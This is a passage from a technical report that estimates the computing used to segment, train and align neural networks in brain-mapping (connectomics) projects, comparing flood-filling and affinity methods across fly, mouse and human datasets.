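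The zebra finch test was the largest. The affinity networks learned from 33 small labelled blocks with a total volume of about 200 cubic micrometres, and then segmented a region of 87 × 84 × 106 micrometres. Fifty hand-traced neurons with a combined length of 97 millimetres served as the answer key. Sheridan and colleagues used two main scores. Variation of information measures how far two segmentations disagree, with zero for a perfect match, and it divides into a part for false merges and a part for false splits. Expected run length is the average distance over which a neuron is traced without error. The table compares the best affinity method, the chained design that also sees the image, with flood-filling:

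| Score | Chained affinity networks | Flood-filling network |
|---|---|---|
| Variation of information (lower is better) | 2.239 | 2.256 |
| of which false merges | 1.436 | 1.118 |
| of which false splits | 0.803 | 1.138 |
| Expected run length (higher is better) | 13.5 micrometres | 16.7 micrometres |
| Operations, relative | 1 | about 100 |

The totals are practically equal, but flood-filling merges fewer neurons and splits more of them. Its error-free runs are longer because the run-length score counts a whole neuron as wrong if it is merged with even a small piece of another. Sheridan and colleagues consider that too harsh, because a proofreader may be able to cut off a small fragment quickly. They designed a third measure that counts the cuts and joins a proofreader would need to make. It ranked the affinity methods in mostly the same order as variation of information, but they couldn't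 apply it to the flood-filling result because it requires the underlying graph of fragments, and they had only the finished segmentation.

Run lengths also depend heavily on the test. In *High-Precision Automated Reconstruction of Neurons with Flood-filling Networks*, Januszewski, Kornfeld and colleagues (2017) reported a mean error-free path of 1.1 millimetres in zebra finch tissue, with only four mergers in 97 millimetres of test neurites. That path is over sixty times as long as the 16.7 micrometres in the later comparison. Sheridan and colleagues cropped the traced neurons to fit their region, which limits how long any run can be, and they warn against comparing run lengths between volumes of different sizes. Cropping alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Neither number reliably predicts how far the method would trace an axon in a whole brain.

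The ranking of the methods also changed with the size of the region, and results on cubes up to 54 micrometres wide did not predict the results on larger ones. All the methods did much worse on large regions unless a mask excluded cell bodies, blood vessels and other material that was rare in the training data. The descriptors also helped in mouse cortex, but the blocks tested were too small to show how the methods would perform on a large volume.

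Sheridan and colleagues developed the descriptors and ran the comparison themselves, which is a reason for some caution. However, the flood-filling baseline was not weak, because it used production segmentations supplied by that method's developers, possibly with adjustments for each dataset. Sheridan's group lacked the computing power and expertise to train and run a flood-filling network, and they think better flood-filling results probably existed by then.

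The hundredfold saving covers only the operations the networks perform on graphics processors during segmentation. It excludes the affinity methods' watershed and agglomeration steps, which run on ordinary processors. It also excludes flood-filling's agglomeration step, which takes substantial graphics-processor work, so leaving it out makes flood-filling look less computationally demanding than it is.

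This count, however, compares both methods at full resolution. A coarse-to-fine version of flood-filling traces large objects in lower-resolution images and uses the full-resolution images only for thin branches, which raises its throughput about fivefold. That would reduce its computation to about 1.4 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel and the gap between the methods to a factor of 20. Affinity networks could probably save some computation in the same way, but nobody had tried it in this comparison.

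### How far the working values could be off

The estimates that follow use 7 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel for flood-filling and 7 × 10^5 for an affinity network. Plausible ranges are:

| Method | Low | Working value | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling network | 1.4 × 10^7 (coarse-to-fine) | 7 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^8 (24 layers, two complete runs) |
| Affinity network | 4 × 10^5 (no overlap between patches) | 7 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^6 (the 2016 network) |

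A project may run flood-filling more than once because comparing the results helps catch false merges. It also isn't always clear whether published totals count a multiply-add as one operation or two, which could change them by a factor of two. Even together, these uncertainties are smaller than the difference between the two methods.

A different design could reduce the computing that flood-filling needs. Januszewski and colleagues suggested larger steps. Steps of 12 × 12 × 6 voxels would reduce the visits to each voxel from 72 to 21, if the network could still follow thin branches of neurons. They also suggested processing the image and the mask in separate branches of the network that join near the end. The image branch would then run only once per voxel, since the image doesn't change between visits. If half of the layers were in the image branch, the total computation would fall by almost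 half.

Recent projects have not settled on one method. Unlike the MICrONS team, Tavakoli and colleagues chose flood-filling, because of its accuracy record.

### Choosing a method when computing is scarce

Flood-filling is practical for a small volume. A teravoxel at 8 × 8 × 40 nm is a cube of tissue about 137 micrometres wide. Segmenting it by flood-filling takes 7 × 10^19 FLOP, or about two days on one H100 at 40% utilisation. An affinity network would need half an hour at the same utilisation, and perhaps two and a half hours at the 8% estimated for the T4. A proofreader can spend two days on a single mouse axon, so flood-filling is worth the extra chip time if its fewer false merges save even that much work per teravoxel.

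This calculation changes when a project can't buy more computing. Sheridan and colleagues estimated that 1,000 graphics processors would need about 226 years to flood-fill a mouse brain, so the hundredfold saving from affinity networks may decide whether the project is possible. A cap on total operations would favour affinity networks even if human labour then cost more.

Affinity networks are also easier to run on whatever hardware is available. Wu and colleagues split their image into independent tasks and put them in a queue that any connected machine could draw from. If a machine dropped out, its task went back into the queue, so the team could use cheap cloud machines that the provider might reclaim. An ordinary four-core processor handled 105,000 voxels per second, an eighth of the T4's speed, at the same price of 11 cents per billion voxels. A limit on advanced AI chips would not necessarily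 stop this kind of work.

Small laboratories benefit as well. Janelia, the research campus where the descriptor method originated, reported that the doctoral student Julia Lyudchik used the method to identify neurons in light-microscope images in five days. She had expected the task to take months. She said one laptop graphics processor is enough to do a lot. Lyudchik was later a lead author on the Tavakoli study, for which the team chose flood-filling.

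Another advantage is that adjusting the result takes little computing. The threshold for joining fragments is used only after the network has finished, so a team can try many thresholds without rerunning the network. In the example settings of the public code, *Local Shape Descriptors (for Neuron Segmentation)*, the thresholds go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02.

Affinity networks do need more temporary storage. Three affinities at four bytes each take 12 bytes per voxel, compared with one byte for the image. The mouse dataset that Wu and colleagues processed had 71 billion voxels, and its affinities filled about 790 gigabytes. The 2019 review also warned that watershed may not get cheaper as fast as neural networks do, so the steps after the network could make up a growing share of the total cost.

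A project could also combine the methods by running an affinity network on the whole volume and flood-filling only where the first result looks doubtful. At the working values, flood-filling 1% of the voxels takes as much computing as running the affinity network on all of them. The combination would then take about 1.4 × 10^6 FLOP per voxel, a fiftieth of the computing needed to flood-fill everything. Whether it would keep most of flood-filling's accuracy depends on how reliably software can find the doubtful places.

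## Estimating the compute used to train the segmentation networks

There are two ways to estimate the training compute of a segmentation network. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and training time. The network method multiplies three times the compute of a forward pass by the amount of image seen in training. Few papers give enough detail for both, but Tavakoli and colleagues' paper on LICONN, their expansion-microscopy method, does.

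### One network, estimated both ways

Tavakoli and colleagues trained their flood-filling network on 32 Nvidia V100 chips for up to 30 days (2.6 × 10^6 seconds). A V100 has a peak of about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives

32 × 1.6 × 10^13 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

At 16-bit precision the peak is about eight times higher, and so is the estimate, at 4 × 10^21.

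For the network method, the design has 20 modules of two layers each. With 32 channels, a layer costs 55,296 FLOP per voxel, so a forward pass over a window of 33 × 33 × 33 voxels costs 40 × 55,296 × 35,937 ≈ 7.9 × 10^10 FLOP. Training took 8.8 million steps with 128 windows per step:

3 × 7.9 × 10^10 × 128 × 8.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about half the 32-bit hardware estimate, and it implies that the chips ran at roughly 20% of their 32-bit peak. The count is the better estimate because it doesn't depend on a guess about the chips' speed, but it assumes that the 128 windows in each step were split among all 32 chips. If every chip had processed 128 windows per step, the V100s would have had to run at over 80% of their 16-bit peak for a month, which is implausible.

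A smaller network in the same study allows a second check. It labels voxels as axon, dendrite or one of several other classes, and was trained on 16 V100s for about 38 hours. The hardware method gives 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP at 32-bit precision. Counting operations gives 1.1 × 10^19, after allowing for the window shrinking by two voxels at every layer.

Training takes less compute than running the network only when the image volume is large. The LICONN cortex images come to about 0.12 teravoxels at the resolution the network used, and one pass over them takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the training compute. One pass over the 310 teravoxels of the MICrONS mouse volume with the same network would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and training would be about 0.6% of that.

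### Why the totals are small

Each weight in a convolution layer takes part in one multiply-add per voxel, or two FLOP. Training triples this, so

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × voxels seen

The same rule of thumb applies to language models, with pieces of text in place of voxels. The LICONN network has 40 × 27 × 32 × 32 ≈ 1.1 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model.

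Parameter count can be a poor guide to how much computing a U-Net needs, because the coarse levels hold most of the weights but process few positions. *TokenUnify* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists the affinity network of Funke and colleagues at 84 million parameters and another common affinity network at 1.5 million. The two networks differ much less in computing than in parameter count.

The other reason is the shortage of labelled data. The zebra finch benchmark has 200 cubic micrometres of labelled tissue, which is 131 million voxels, or 0.02% of the full 663-gigavoxel image. People have to label the tissue, which is slow. Tavakoli and colleagues avoided some of this work by training three models in succession. They painted 162 pieces of neurons by hand to train the first model, corrected its output to train the second, and corrected the second's output to train the third. The last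 round of corrections supplied 854 axons and dendrites.

Training can reuse the same voxels many times, so a small training set does not by itself cap the compute. But the repetition eventually stops improving the network. Januszewski and colleagues saved a copy of their 2016 network every hour, tested each copy on a separate block, and stopped training when the scores no longer improved.

### Training on a supercomputer, and on a few chips

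In *Scaling Distributed Training of Flood-Filling Networks on HPC Infrastructure for Brain Mapping*, Dong, Keçeli and colleagues (2019) trained a 24-layer flood-filling network on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The training data was a single block of fly brain, 520 voxels on a side. They split each training step across as many as 2,048 nodes, each with one Intel processor, and averaged the results before the next step.

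One training run used only about 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in seven hours at 40% utilisation. The run took 8,317 steps on 1,024 nodes, and each node processed eight windows per step. That makes 6.8 × 10^7 windows, at 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP each. The network processed each voxel of its training block about 17,000 times on average. Its segmentation was nearly as accurate as the published flood-filling network's, with a Rand error of 0.107 against 0.097 (zero is perfect).

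The hardware method would overstate the compute used here about thirtyfold if it assumed 40% utilisation. All 2,048 nodes together processed 1,008 windows per second, which works out to less than 2% of their peak speed. A single node with better settings processed 10 to 12 windows per second, over 20 times the average per node when all 2,048 ran together.

Dong and colleagues also found that larger batches shorten training, but the network learns less from each window. A team that uses larger batches to finish sooner therefore needs more FLOP to reach the same accuracy.

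An affinity network can be trained on very little hardware. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* describes one for a block of mouse visual cortex that was trained on four Titan X Pascal chips, each with a peak of 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The network's labelled data, 1.29 billion voxels, is a large set for this field but covers only about 660 cubic micrometres.

Where the table gives an estimate per day, the total depends on how long the chips ran, but even a month on the 32 K40s would come to only 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

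| Network | Hardware and time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling, Tavakoli and colleagues | 32 V100s, up to 30 days | 2.7 × 10^20 |
| Voxel classifier, Tavakoli and colleagues | 16 V100s, 38 hours | about 10^19 |
| Flood-filling, Dong and colleagues, 8,317 steps | 1,024 Theta nodes | about 10^19 |
| Flood-filling, Dong and colleagues, to 95% accuracy | 1,024 Theta nodes, 4 hours | about 10^18 |
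| Flood-filling, Januszewski and colleagues (2016) | 32 K40s | 5 × 10^18 per day |
| Affinity, *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* | 4 Titan X Pascals | 1.5 × 10^18 per day |

### Retraining and searching for good settings

A network trained on one dataset often does poorly on another with different staining or resolution, so teams retrain. For their comparison, Sheridan and colleagues had to train at least 18 networks, one for each affinity design and dataset. At 5 × 10^19 FLOP each, a high estimate, the comparison would have taken 9 × 10^20 FLOP. If each of the three successive LICONN models used as much compute as the final one, together they took 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

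Hyperparameter searches multiply the compute in the same way, because a team has to try many learning rates, depths and batch sizes. A hundred full training runs of the LICONN network would take 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice a search takes less, because a team can spot bad settings early. Dong and colleagues, for example, compared learning rates after 10,000 steps.

### Pretraining on unlabelled images

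Self-supervised pretraining could raise the figure much further because it needs no labels, and microscopes have already produced petabytes of suitable images. The network first learns to predict hidden parts of these images, and the team then fine-tunes it on the small labelled set.

Chen and colleagues pretrained on more than a terabyte of fly, mouse, rat and human brain images, using 32 Nvidia A40 chips for 400 epochs (nominal passes through the data). They report that pretraining improved segmentation by 45%. This matches the better of their two large mouse tests, where variation of information fell from 1.78 to 1.00. In the other, it fell 26%, from 0.66 to 0.48. They also tested networks of up to a billion parameters, and accuracy kept improving with size, which gives other groups a reason to build bigger ones.

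A rough upper estimate for this kind of work assumes a billion parameters, 10^12 voxels seen 400 times, and about 1,000 voxels in each of the patches that the network treats as single units:

6 × 10^9 × (400 × 10^12 / 1,000) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The patch size is a guess, and the compute estimate is inversely proportional to it. On the same assumptions, the 28-million-parameter network that Chen and colleagues mainly used would need 7 × 10^19 operations to train.

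Not all recent work uses larger machines. *AFFMAE* (2026) presents a pretraining method for high-resolution microscopy that runs on desktop hardware, using pretraining data from an electron-microscopy archive. A desktop graphics processor with a peak of 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s could do at most about 2 × 10^20 FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation. *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (2026) examines another approach, adapting a general-purpose vision model. The brain-mapping team then needs compute only for the adaptation, though somebody else has already used compute to train the original model.

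For comparison, *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), from a neighbouring field, pretrained models on brain-activity scans at six dataset sizes. Its experiments used a total of about 10,347 chip-hours, nearly all on A800s. At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput, that is 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

Pretraining could still take a lot of compute if a team used all its images. One pass over the 310 teravoxels of the mouse volume with the billion-parameter network above would take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching 10^23 would take more than 50 passes. But a whole mouse brain has about 2 × 10^17 voxels, and a single pass over it would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. No published segmentation network has needed close to that much data, and a team could train on a small sample of the brain instead.

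### Synthetic neurons

Generated examples are another way around the shortage of labels. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research model that generates the shapes of neuron fragments. The model starts from a random cloud of 8,192 points and moves them in small steps until they lie on the surface of a plausible piece of axon or dendrite, within a sphere 10 micrometres in radius. Its axon training examples came from 1,795 proofread mouse axons. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that human experts could not tell the generated fragments from real ones.

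The shapes are training data for the classifier in PATHFINDER that judges whether joined fragments look like a real neuron. They are not used to train the segmentation network. The classifier needs implausible examples as well as plausible ones, so Rieger and colleagues trained a version of MoGen on axons wrongly fused on purpose. They replaced 10% of the implausible examples with generated ones and kept all the plausible examples real. Since the two classes are equally common in training, synthetic shapes made up about 5% of the training examples.

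The errors left in the final reconstruction fell from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon, a drop of 4.4%. Rieger and colleagues estimated that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain. They divided an earlier estimate of 300,000 person-years by 84, to account for the savings from PATHFINDER, and took 4.4% of the result. This assumes that labour falls in proportion to errors.

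The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose from 93.9% with only real data to 94.6% when 10% of the data was synthetic. It fell to 93.7% when half the data was synthetic and to 66.7% when all of it was.

MoGen has 10.7 million parameters and trained on 16 A100 chips for about three weeks. The hardware method gives up to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP at 16-bit precision, while counting operations gives at most 3 × 10^20. Generating the shapes took roughly 16 times as much compute as training the model, or at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the operation count, because the team made 126 million shapes and each required about 200 forward passes. The classifier's training used only 2.5 million of them, so a project trying to save compute could have generated about a fiftieth as many.

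Januszewski and Rieger say that Google is also exploring synthetic electron-microscope images. The segmentation networks could be trained on these images, and labelled data would then no longer limit how long it is worth training them.

### The range for one network

Training one segmentation network takes between about 10^18 and 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The low end comes from the four-hour run on Theta, and the high end allows for 16-bit arithmetic at good utilisation or for large-scale pretraining. One of the lower figures in AI regulation, 10^23 FLOP, is about 100,000 times the low end, 20 times the high end, and 370 times the count for the LICONN network.

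## Checking the estimate against finished reconstructions

A finished reconstruction can be used to test the estimate if its makers recorded both the hardware and the running time. For Google's largest projects, public accounts give the type of chip but not how long the chips ran. For the other large volumes, the totals below are calculated from voxel counts. The most complete comparison comes from a much smaller piece of tissue.

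### A small volume with chips, time and operations on record

Sheridan and colleagues compared the methods on a zebra finch region of 478 gigavoxels, at 9 × 9 × 20 nm per voxel. They recorded the chips, the running time and the number of operations for each method. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Method | Chips | Time | FLOP | FLOP per voxel | Share of 32-bit peak speed |
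|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling network | 1,000 P100s | 3.1 hours | 7.1 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^8 | about 64% |
| One affinity network with shape descriptors | 60 RTX 2080 Tis | 2.6 hours | 4.4 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^5 | 6% |
| Two chained affinity networks | 24 V100s | 10.5 hours | 8.7 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^6 | 6% |

The estimate for the single affinity network is about 30% above the working value of 7 × 10^5 FLOP per voxel, which is about as close as this kind of estimate can get. The estimate for flood-filling is twice its working value of 7 × 10^7. A 24-layer network would account for some of the gap, since it needs about 9 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel, and a second run over part of the volume could account for the rest. This explanation is a guess, but the operation count implies that the P100s ran at 64% of their peak speed for three hours, which is suspiciously high for this kind of work. That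 speed would make sense if the count covered more runs than the three hours did. At the working value, the P100s would have run at about 30% of their peak.

The affinity networks had low utilisation. They performed 160 times fewer operations than flood-filling (for the single network) but used only 20 times less chip time, on chips of broadly similar speed. Converting an affinity network's chip-hours into FLOP at the 40% utilisation typical of large training runs therefore overstates the total by a factor of six or seven.

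### The fruit fly

In 2019 Google published the first automated segmentation of a whole fly brain. Li and Maitin-Shepard (2019), in *An Interactive, Automated 3D Reconstruction of a Fly Brain*, describe slices 40 nanometres thick and more than 40 trillion pixels of images. The team ran flood-filling networks on "thousands of Cloud TPUs", which are Google's own AI chips. At the working value, one pass over all 40 teravoxels takes

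4 × 10^13 × 7 × 10^7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP

If the networks ran at half resolution within each slice, as in the large cortex projects, the total falls to 7 × 10^20.

The hardware is consistent with this but provides only a weak check, because "thousands" of chips could fit almost any plausible estimate when the running time is unknown. Google rented its second-generation TPUs in boards of four chips, with a combined peak of about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the team had 2,000 such boards running at 10% of their peak, they would have performed 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP in a little under a day. The 10% figure is cautious because networks with only 32 channels leave much of a TPU's multiplication hardware idle. In a month, the same boards would have performed more than 30 times as much computation.

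The calculation also leaves out some of the work. The flood-filling networks did poorly where consecutive slices were misaligned or missing, so the team stabilised the images locally as the network traced each neuron, and used another network to generate substitutes for missing slices.

The hemibrain, a large part of the central brain of one female fly, has a more detailed published description. For *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) cut the brain into slabs 20 micrometres thick and imaged 13 of them with ion-beam microscopes. This produced 26 trillion voxels, each 8 × 8 × 8 nm, more than half as many as in the whole-brain dataset.

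The flood-filling networks ran at three resolutions, with voxels of 32, 16 and 8 nm. The two coarser copies of the images add only 14% to the number of voxels. A complete pass at all three resolutions would take 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If working from coarse to fine raised throughput fivefold here, the total would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

Several other steps also used neural networks. The slabs differed in appearance, and a flood-filling network trained on two of them did badly on the others. Scheffer and colleagues trained additional networks to make the images look alike, so they did not have to label examples in every slab. The two labelled slabs supplied about five billion voxels of training data, which is a large set for this field but only 0.02% of the hemibrain. Flood-filling networks also did the joining step, called agglomeration. It raised the expected error-free path along a neuron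 from 163 to 585 micrometres, though with many more false merges. The calculated total does not include the operations for this step.

FlyWire is a useful comparison because it uses the same whole-brain images as Google's 2019 reconstruction. *AI for whole brain circuit mapping* describes Macrina as the manager of the computing team that produced the automatic reconstructions for both FlyWire and MICrONS. If FlyWire used an affinity network like the one in MICrONS, a pass over 40 teravoxels would take 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 7 × 10^18 at half resolution. A hundred T4 chips, running at the speed Wu and colleagues measured, would finish the full-resolution pass in just over five days. At their price of 11 cents per billion voxels, that pass would cost about $4,400.

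The computing is hardest to estimate for the newest of these fly datasets, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* lists flood-filling networks among the tools. The number of neurons does not determine the number of voxels, so an estimate has to assume a size for the images. If they held 50 to 150 teravoxels, flood-filling would take between 3.5 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

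Segmenting a fly brain takes on the order of 10^21 FLOP with flood-filling and 10^19 with an affinity network. The flood-filling figure is comparable to the high end of the estimates for training a single segmentation network, so for a brain this small, training and inference can take similar amounts of computing.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and of human cortex

MICrONS and H01 are about the same size but come from teams that chose different methods. The mouse volume measures 1.4 × 0.87 × 0.84 mm, according to the MICrONS Consortium, which makes it slightly over a cubic millimetre. *Petascale neural circuit reconstruction* describes the affinity-based pipeline. The network processed about 310 teravoxels:

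3.1 × 10^14 × 7 × 10^5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Affinity networks in general use between 4 × 10^5 and 2 × 10^6 FLOP per voxel, which would put the total between 1.2 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP. At the T4 speed, the job would take about 11 years on one chip, or four days on a thousand, and would cost roughly $34,000, much less than running five electron microscopes for six months. Wu's group measured that speed with a similar network on another piece of mouse cortex, so the time and price are only rough estimates.

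For H01, the human sample, Shapson-Coe and colleagues used flood-filling networks at several resolutions. Google Research's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* again reports thousands of Cloud TPUs. The finest resolution used for processing gives about 350 teravoxels, so a full pass takes

3.5 × 10^14 × 7 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP

With the fivefold saving from working coarse to fine, the reconstruction would take about 5 × 10^21 operations. The 2,000 hypothetical TPU boards would need less than two days with that saving and about eight without it. Both times are believable for a project of this size.

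Agglomeration would add to the total. Wherever two fragments touch and might belong together, the software starts one flood-filling run from a point in each and merges the fragments if the results are consistent. The proofread neurons in H01 consist of 365,404 fragments and are a tiny part of the sample, so agglomeration must have taken an enormous number of these runs. Each run covers only a small region, though, so repeated tracing of the entire volume would probably add more computation than agglomeration.

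The table compares the large reconstructions. The lower values for flood-filling on the hemibrain and H01 assume the fivefold coarse-to-fine saving, and those for the whole fly brain assume half resolution within each slice.

| Reconstruction | Method | Teravoxels | Calculated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fly brain, Google | Flood-filling | 10 to 40 | 7 × 10^20 to 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Hemibrain | Flood-filling | 26 | 4 × 10^20 to 2.1 × 10^21 |
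| Whole fly brain, FlyWire | Affinity (assumed) | 10 to 40 | 7 × 10^18 to 2.8 × 10^19 |
| MICrONS, mouse cortex | Affinity | 310 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| H01, human cortex | Flood-filling | 350 | 5 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^22 |

H01 has only 13% more voxels than MICrONS, but a full flood-filling pass over it takes over a hundred times as many operations as the method used on MICrONS. Even the coarse-to-fine version of flood-filling takes more than 20 times as many. If the teams had swapped methods, the mouse volume would have needed 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the human volume 2.5 × 10^20. The difference comes from the method, and whether the tissue is human or mouse has almost no effect. The hemibrain has less than a tenth as many voxels as the mouse volume but may have taken ten times as much computing, also because of the method.

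This makes it risky to quote a single figure for "a cubic millimetre of cortex". If a regulator asked both teams for their total operations, one total would be about 100 times the other, even though neuroscientists use the two datasets in much the same way. The chip-hours would probably differ by less, closer to the factor of 20 in the zebra finch comparison.

### How such checks go wrong

The most common mistake is to multiply chip time by peak speed, which assumes the chips ran at that speed throughout. For the MICrONS volume, multiplying the 11 years on a T4 (3.5 × 10^8 seconds) by the chip's 32-bit peak of 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s gives 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, 13 times the calculated total. Manufacturers often list the 16-bit peak first, which for the T4 is about 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Using that figure gives 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would make the affinity network appear to need as many operations as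 flood-filling.

Chip time can also mislead when two programs differ greatly in how efficiently they use the hardware. *A Multicore Path to Connectomics-on-Demand* (Matveev, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2017) describes a pipeline that processed a terabyte of images in under four hours on one machine with 72 processor cores. It compares this with an earlier system that took four and a half weeks to process the same amount of data with 27 graphics cards and 100 processor cores. Multiplying peak speed by time gives about 3 × 10^20 FLOP for the earlier system's graphics cards and about 7 × 10^16 for the single machine, a ratio of more than 4,000.

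The two systems used different networks, and the graphics cards may have sat idle while other stages ran, so the ratio doesn't reliably measure the difference in operations performed. But the number of operations probably did differ. A simple way to label every pixel is to run the network separately on a patch around each one, which repeats most of the arithmetic for neighbouring pixels. Matveev and colleagues shared the intermediate results instead and needed 284 times fewer computations. They also reached 80% of a processor's peak speed on a single thread, compared with 20% for the standard software they tested. Someone who knows only the hardware and the running time can't tell whether the chips were repeating arithmetic or sitting idle.

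Estimating from elapsed time causes a related error when a pipeline switches between kinds of hardware. In the zebra finch test, the affinity network ran for 2.6 hours on 60 graphics processors. Watershed then took 2.2 hours and agglomeration 5.5 hours, both on 100 ordinary processors. Multiplying the 60 graphics processors by the whole ten hours would overstate their use fourfold.

Repeated runs, by contrast, make the calculated totals too low, because those totals assume that each network goes over the volume once at each resolution. A team that runs flood-filling twice to compare the results will use twice as much computing, and a team that discovers a fault halfway through may have to start again. Because of this risk, Wu and colleagues let users inspect the output while the network was still running. A paper that reports only the final run will leave out the computing used in trial and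 abandoned runs.

Counting published versions of a segmentation can also overstate the number of times the network was run. The MICrONS Consortium offers eight public versions of the segmentation of the larger part of its volume, but they are snapshots of the same segmentation at different stages of correction. H01 has two published agglomerations, one with fewer splits and the other with fewer false merges. Both start from the same fragments, so the team did not have to segment the images twice.

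A second-generation "Cloud TPU" could mean a board with four chips, each with two cores. If "thousands of Cloud TPUs" refers to boards, a reader who takes them for chips will underestimate the computing power by a factor of four, and one who takes them for cores will underestimate it by a factor of eight.

Cloud pricing also makes it harder to work out a project's computing time from its bill. In 2019, Google charged 45 cents an hour for a guaranteed K80 chip and 13.5 cents for a preemptible one, which it could take back at any moment. An auditor who divided a bill for preemptible chips by the guaranteed price would therefore count less than a third of the hours used.

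Interruptions also add computing, because another machine has to restart the unfinished task from scratch. If one task in ten lost its machine halfway through, the extra computing would be only about 5%. But the queue Wu's group used hides a task in progress from other machines only for a fixed period, so if the team set that period too short, two machines could process the same task even when nothing had failed. The bill would then include both copies, even though the task's voxels were counted only once.

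Preemption and an extra run change the total by a factor of two at most, unless something goes badly wrong, while confusing peak with sustained speed can change it by a factor of ten or a hundred. The voxel count and the method are therefore usually a better basis for an estimate than a partial description of the hardware. The zebra finch results suggest that estimates made this way are accurate to within a factor of about two when the number of runs is known.

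### Larger runs ahead

Aurora, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, may provide the next test of the calculation. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI-Guided Brain Mapping* describes segmenting one teravoxel on up to 1,024 of the machine's nodes. The researchers ran several copies of the network on each graphics processor, a common way to keep a chip busy when one copy can't use its full capacity. They expected to segment a petavoxel on the full machine soon afterwards.

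If Argonne uses flood-filling networks on Aurora, as it did in its earlier work on Theta, reconstructing the petavoxel dataset will take 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Aurora has more than 10,000 nodes with six graphics processors each, and its combined 32-bit peak is about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10% of that peak, the run would take two and a half days. At the 2% that the largest training runs on Theta achieved, it would take 12 days. A published running time would therefore be good evidence of how efficiently flood-filling runs on very large machines, which the smaller datasets can't provide.

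Medical Xpress (2024) reported in May 2024 that the H01 team would also work on a larger target, the mouse hippocampal formation, which is important for memory. For that project, the calculation is only a forecast and depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose the microscopes produce 25 petabytes at one byte per pixel, about 18 times as much data as for H01. Halving the resolution within each section, as before, leaves 6.3 × 10^15 voxels for the networks to process.

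A full flood-filling pass over that many voxels would take 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and a coarse-to-fine one about 9 × 10^22. An affinity network would take 4.4 × 10^21, which may be less than the H01 team used on its cubic millimetre. On 1,000 H100s, the full flood-filling pass would take about 13 days at 40% utilisation, and the affinity network would take less than a day even at 6%. On ten H100s, the full flood-filling pass would take about three and a half years and the affinity network about three months.

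## Adding alignment, synapse detection and proofreading

The totals so far cover only segmentation. Most of the stages before and after it need modest amounts of computing, but proofreading could take more operations than segmentation if a general-purpose AI model did it instead of people.

### Alignment

*Petascale pipeline for precise alignment of images from serial section electron microscopy* (Popovych, Macrina and colleagues, 2024) describes the networks that aligned the MICrONS mouse volume and, in an improved version, a whole fly brain. In the improved version, one network turns each image into an encoding that keeps the outlines of cells and suppresses dust and knife marks. A second network compares the encodings of two sections and calculates how far each pixel must move. The software starts with very coarse images and repeats the process at finer resolutions. It also compares each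 section with several earlier ones and takes a kind of median of the results, so that one damaged section doesn't misalign all those after it.

Aligning the mouse volume took 230 hours on a cluster that averaged 1,200 T4 chips, or 276,000 chip-hours. At the speed Wu and colleagues measured for a U-Net on the same type of chip, segmenting the volume would take about 98,000. Alignment therefore used nearly three times as much chip time as an affinity network would. Popovych and colleagues don't report the number of operations, but at 8% of the T4's 32-bit peak, the utilisation estimated for the U-Net, it comes to

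276,000 × 3,600 × 8 × 10^12 × 0.08 ≈ 6 × 10^20 FLOP

At 40% utilisation it would be 3 × 10^21.

Aligning the fly brain took 240 hours on 128 newer chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation. If they were A100s running at the same 8% of their 32-bit peak, which is about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the total is 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. This is at least six times the estimate for segmenting that brain with an affinity network, but a fifteenth of the estimate for a full flood-filling pass. The improved version also fine-tunes every alignment while it runs, which adds some computing.

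Training the alignment networks took very little computing. The fly project used four pairs of networks, one pair for each resolution, and trained each pair for 72 hours on a single chip. That is about 8 × 10^18 FLOP in total at 40% utilisation. The networks need no hand-labelled examples because they learn by making neighbouring sections match.

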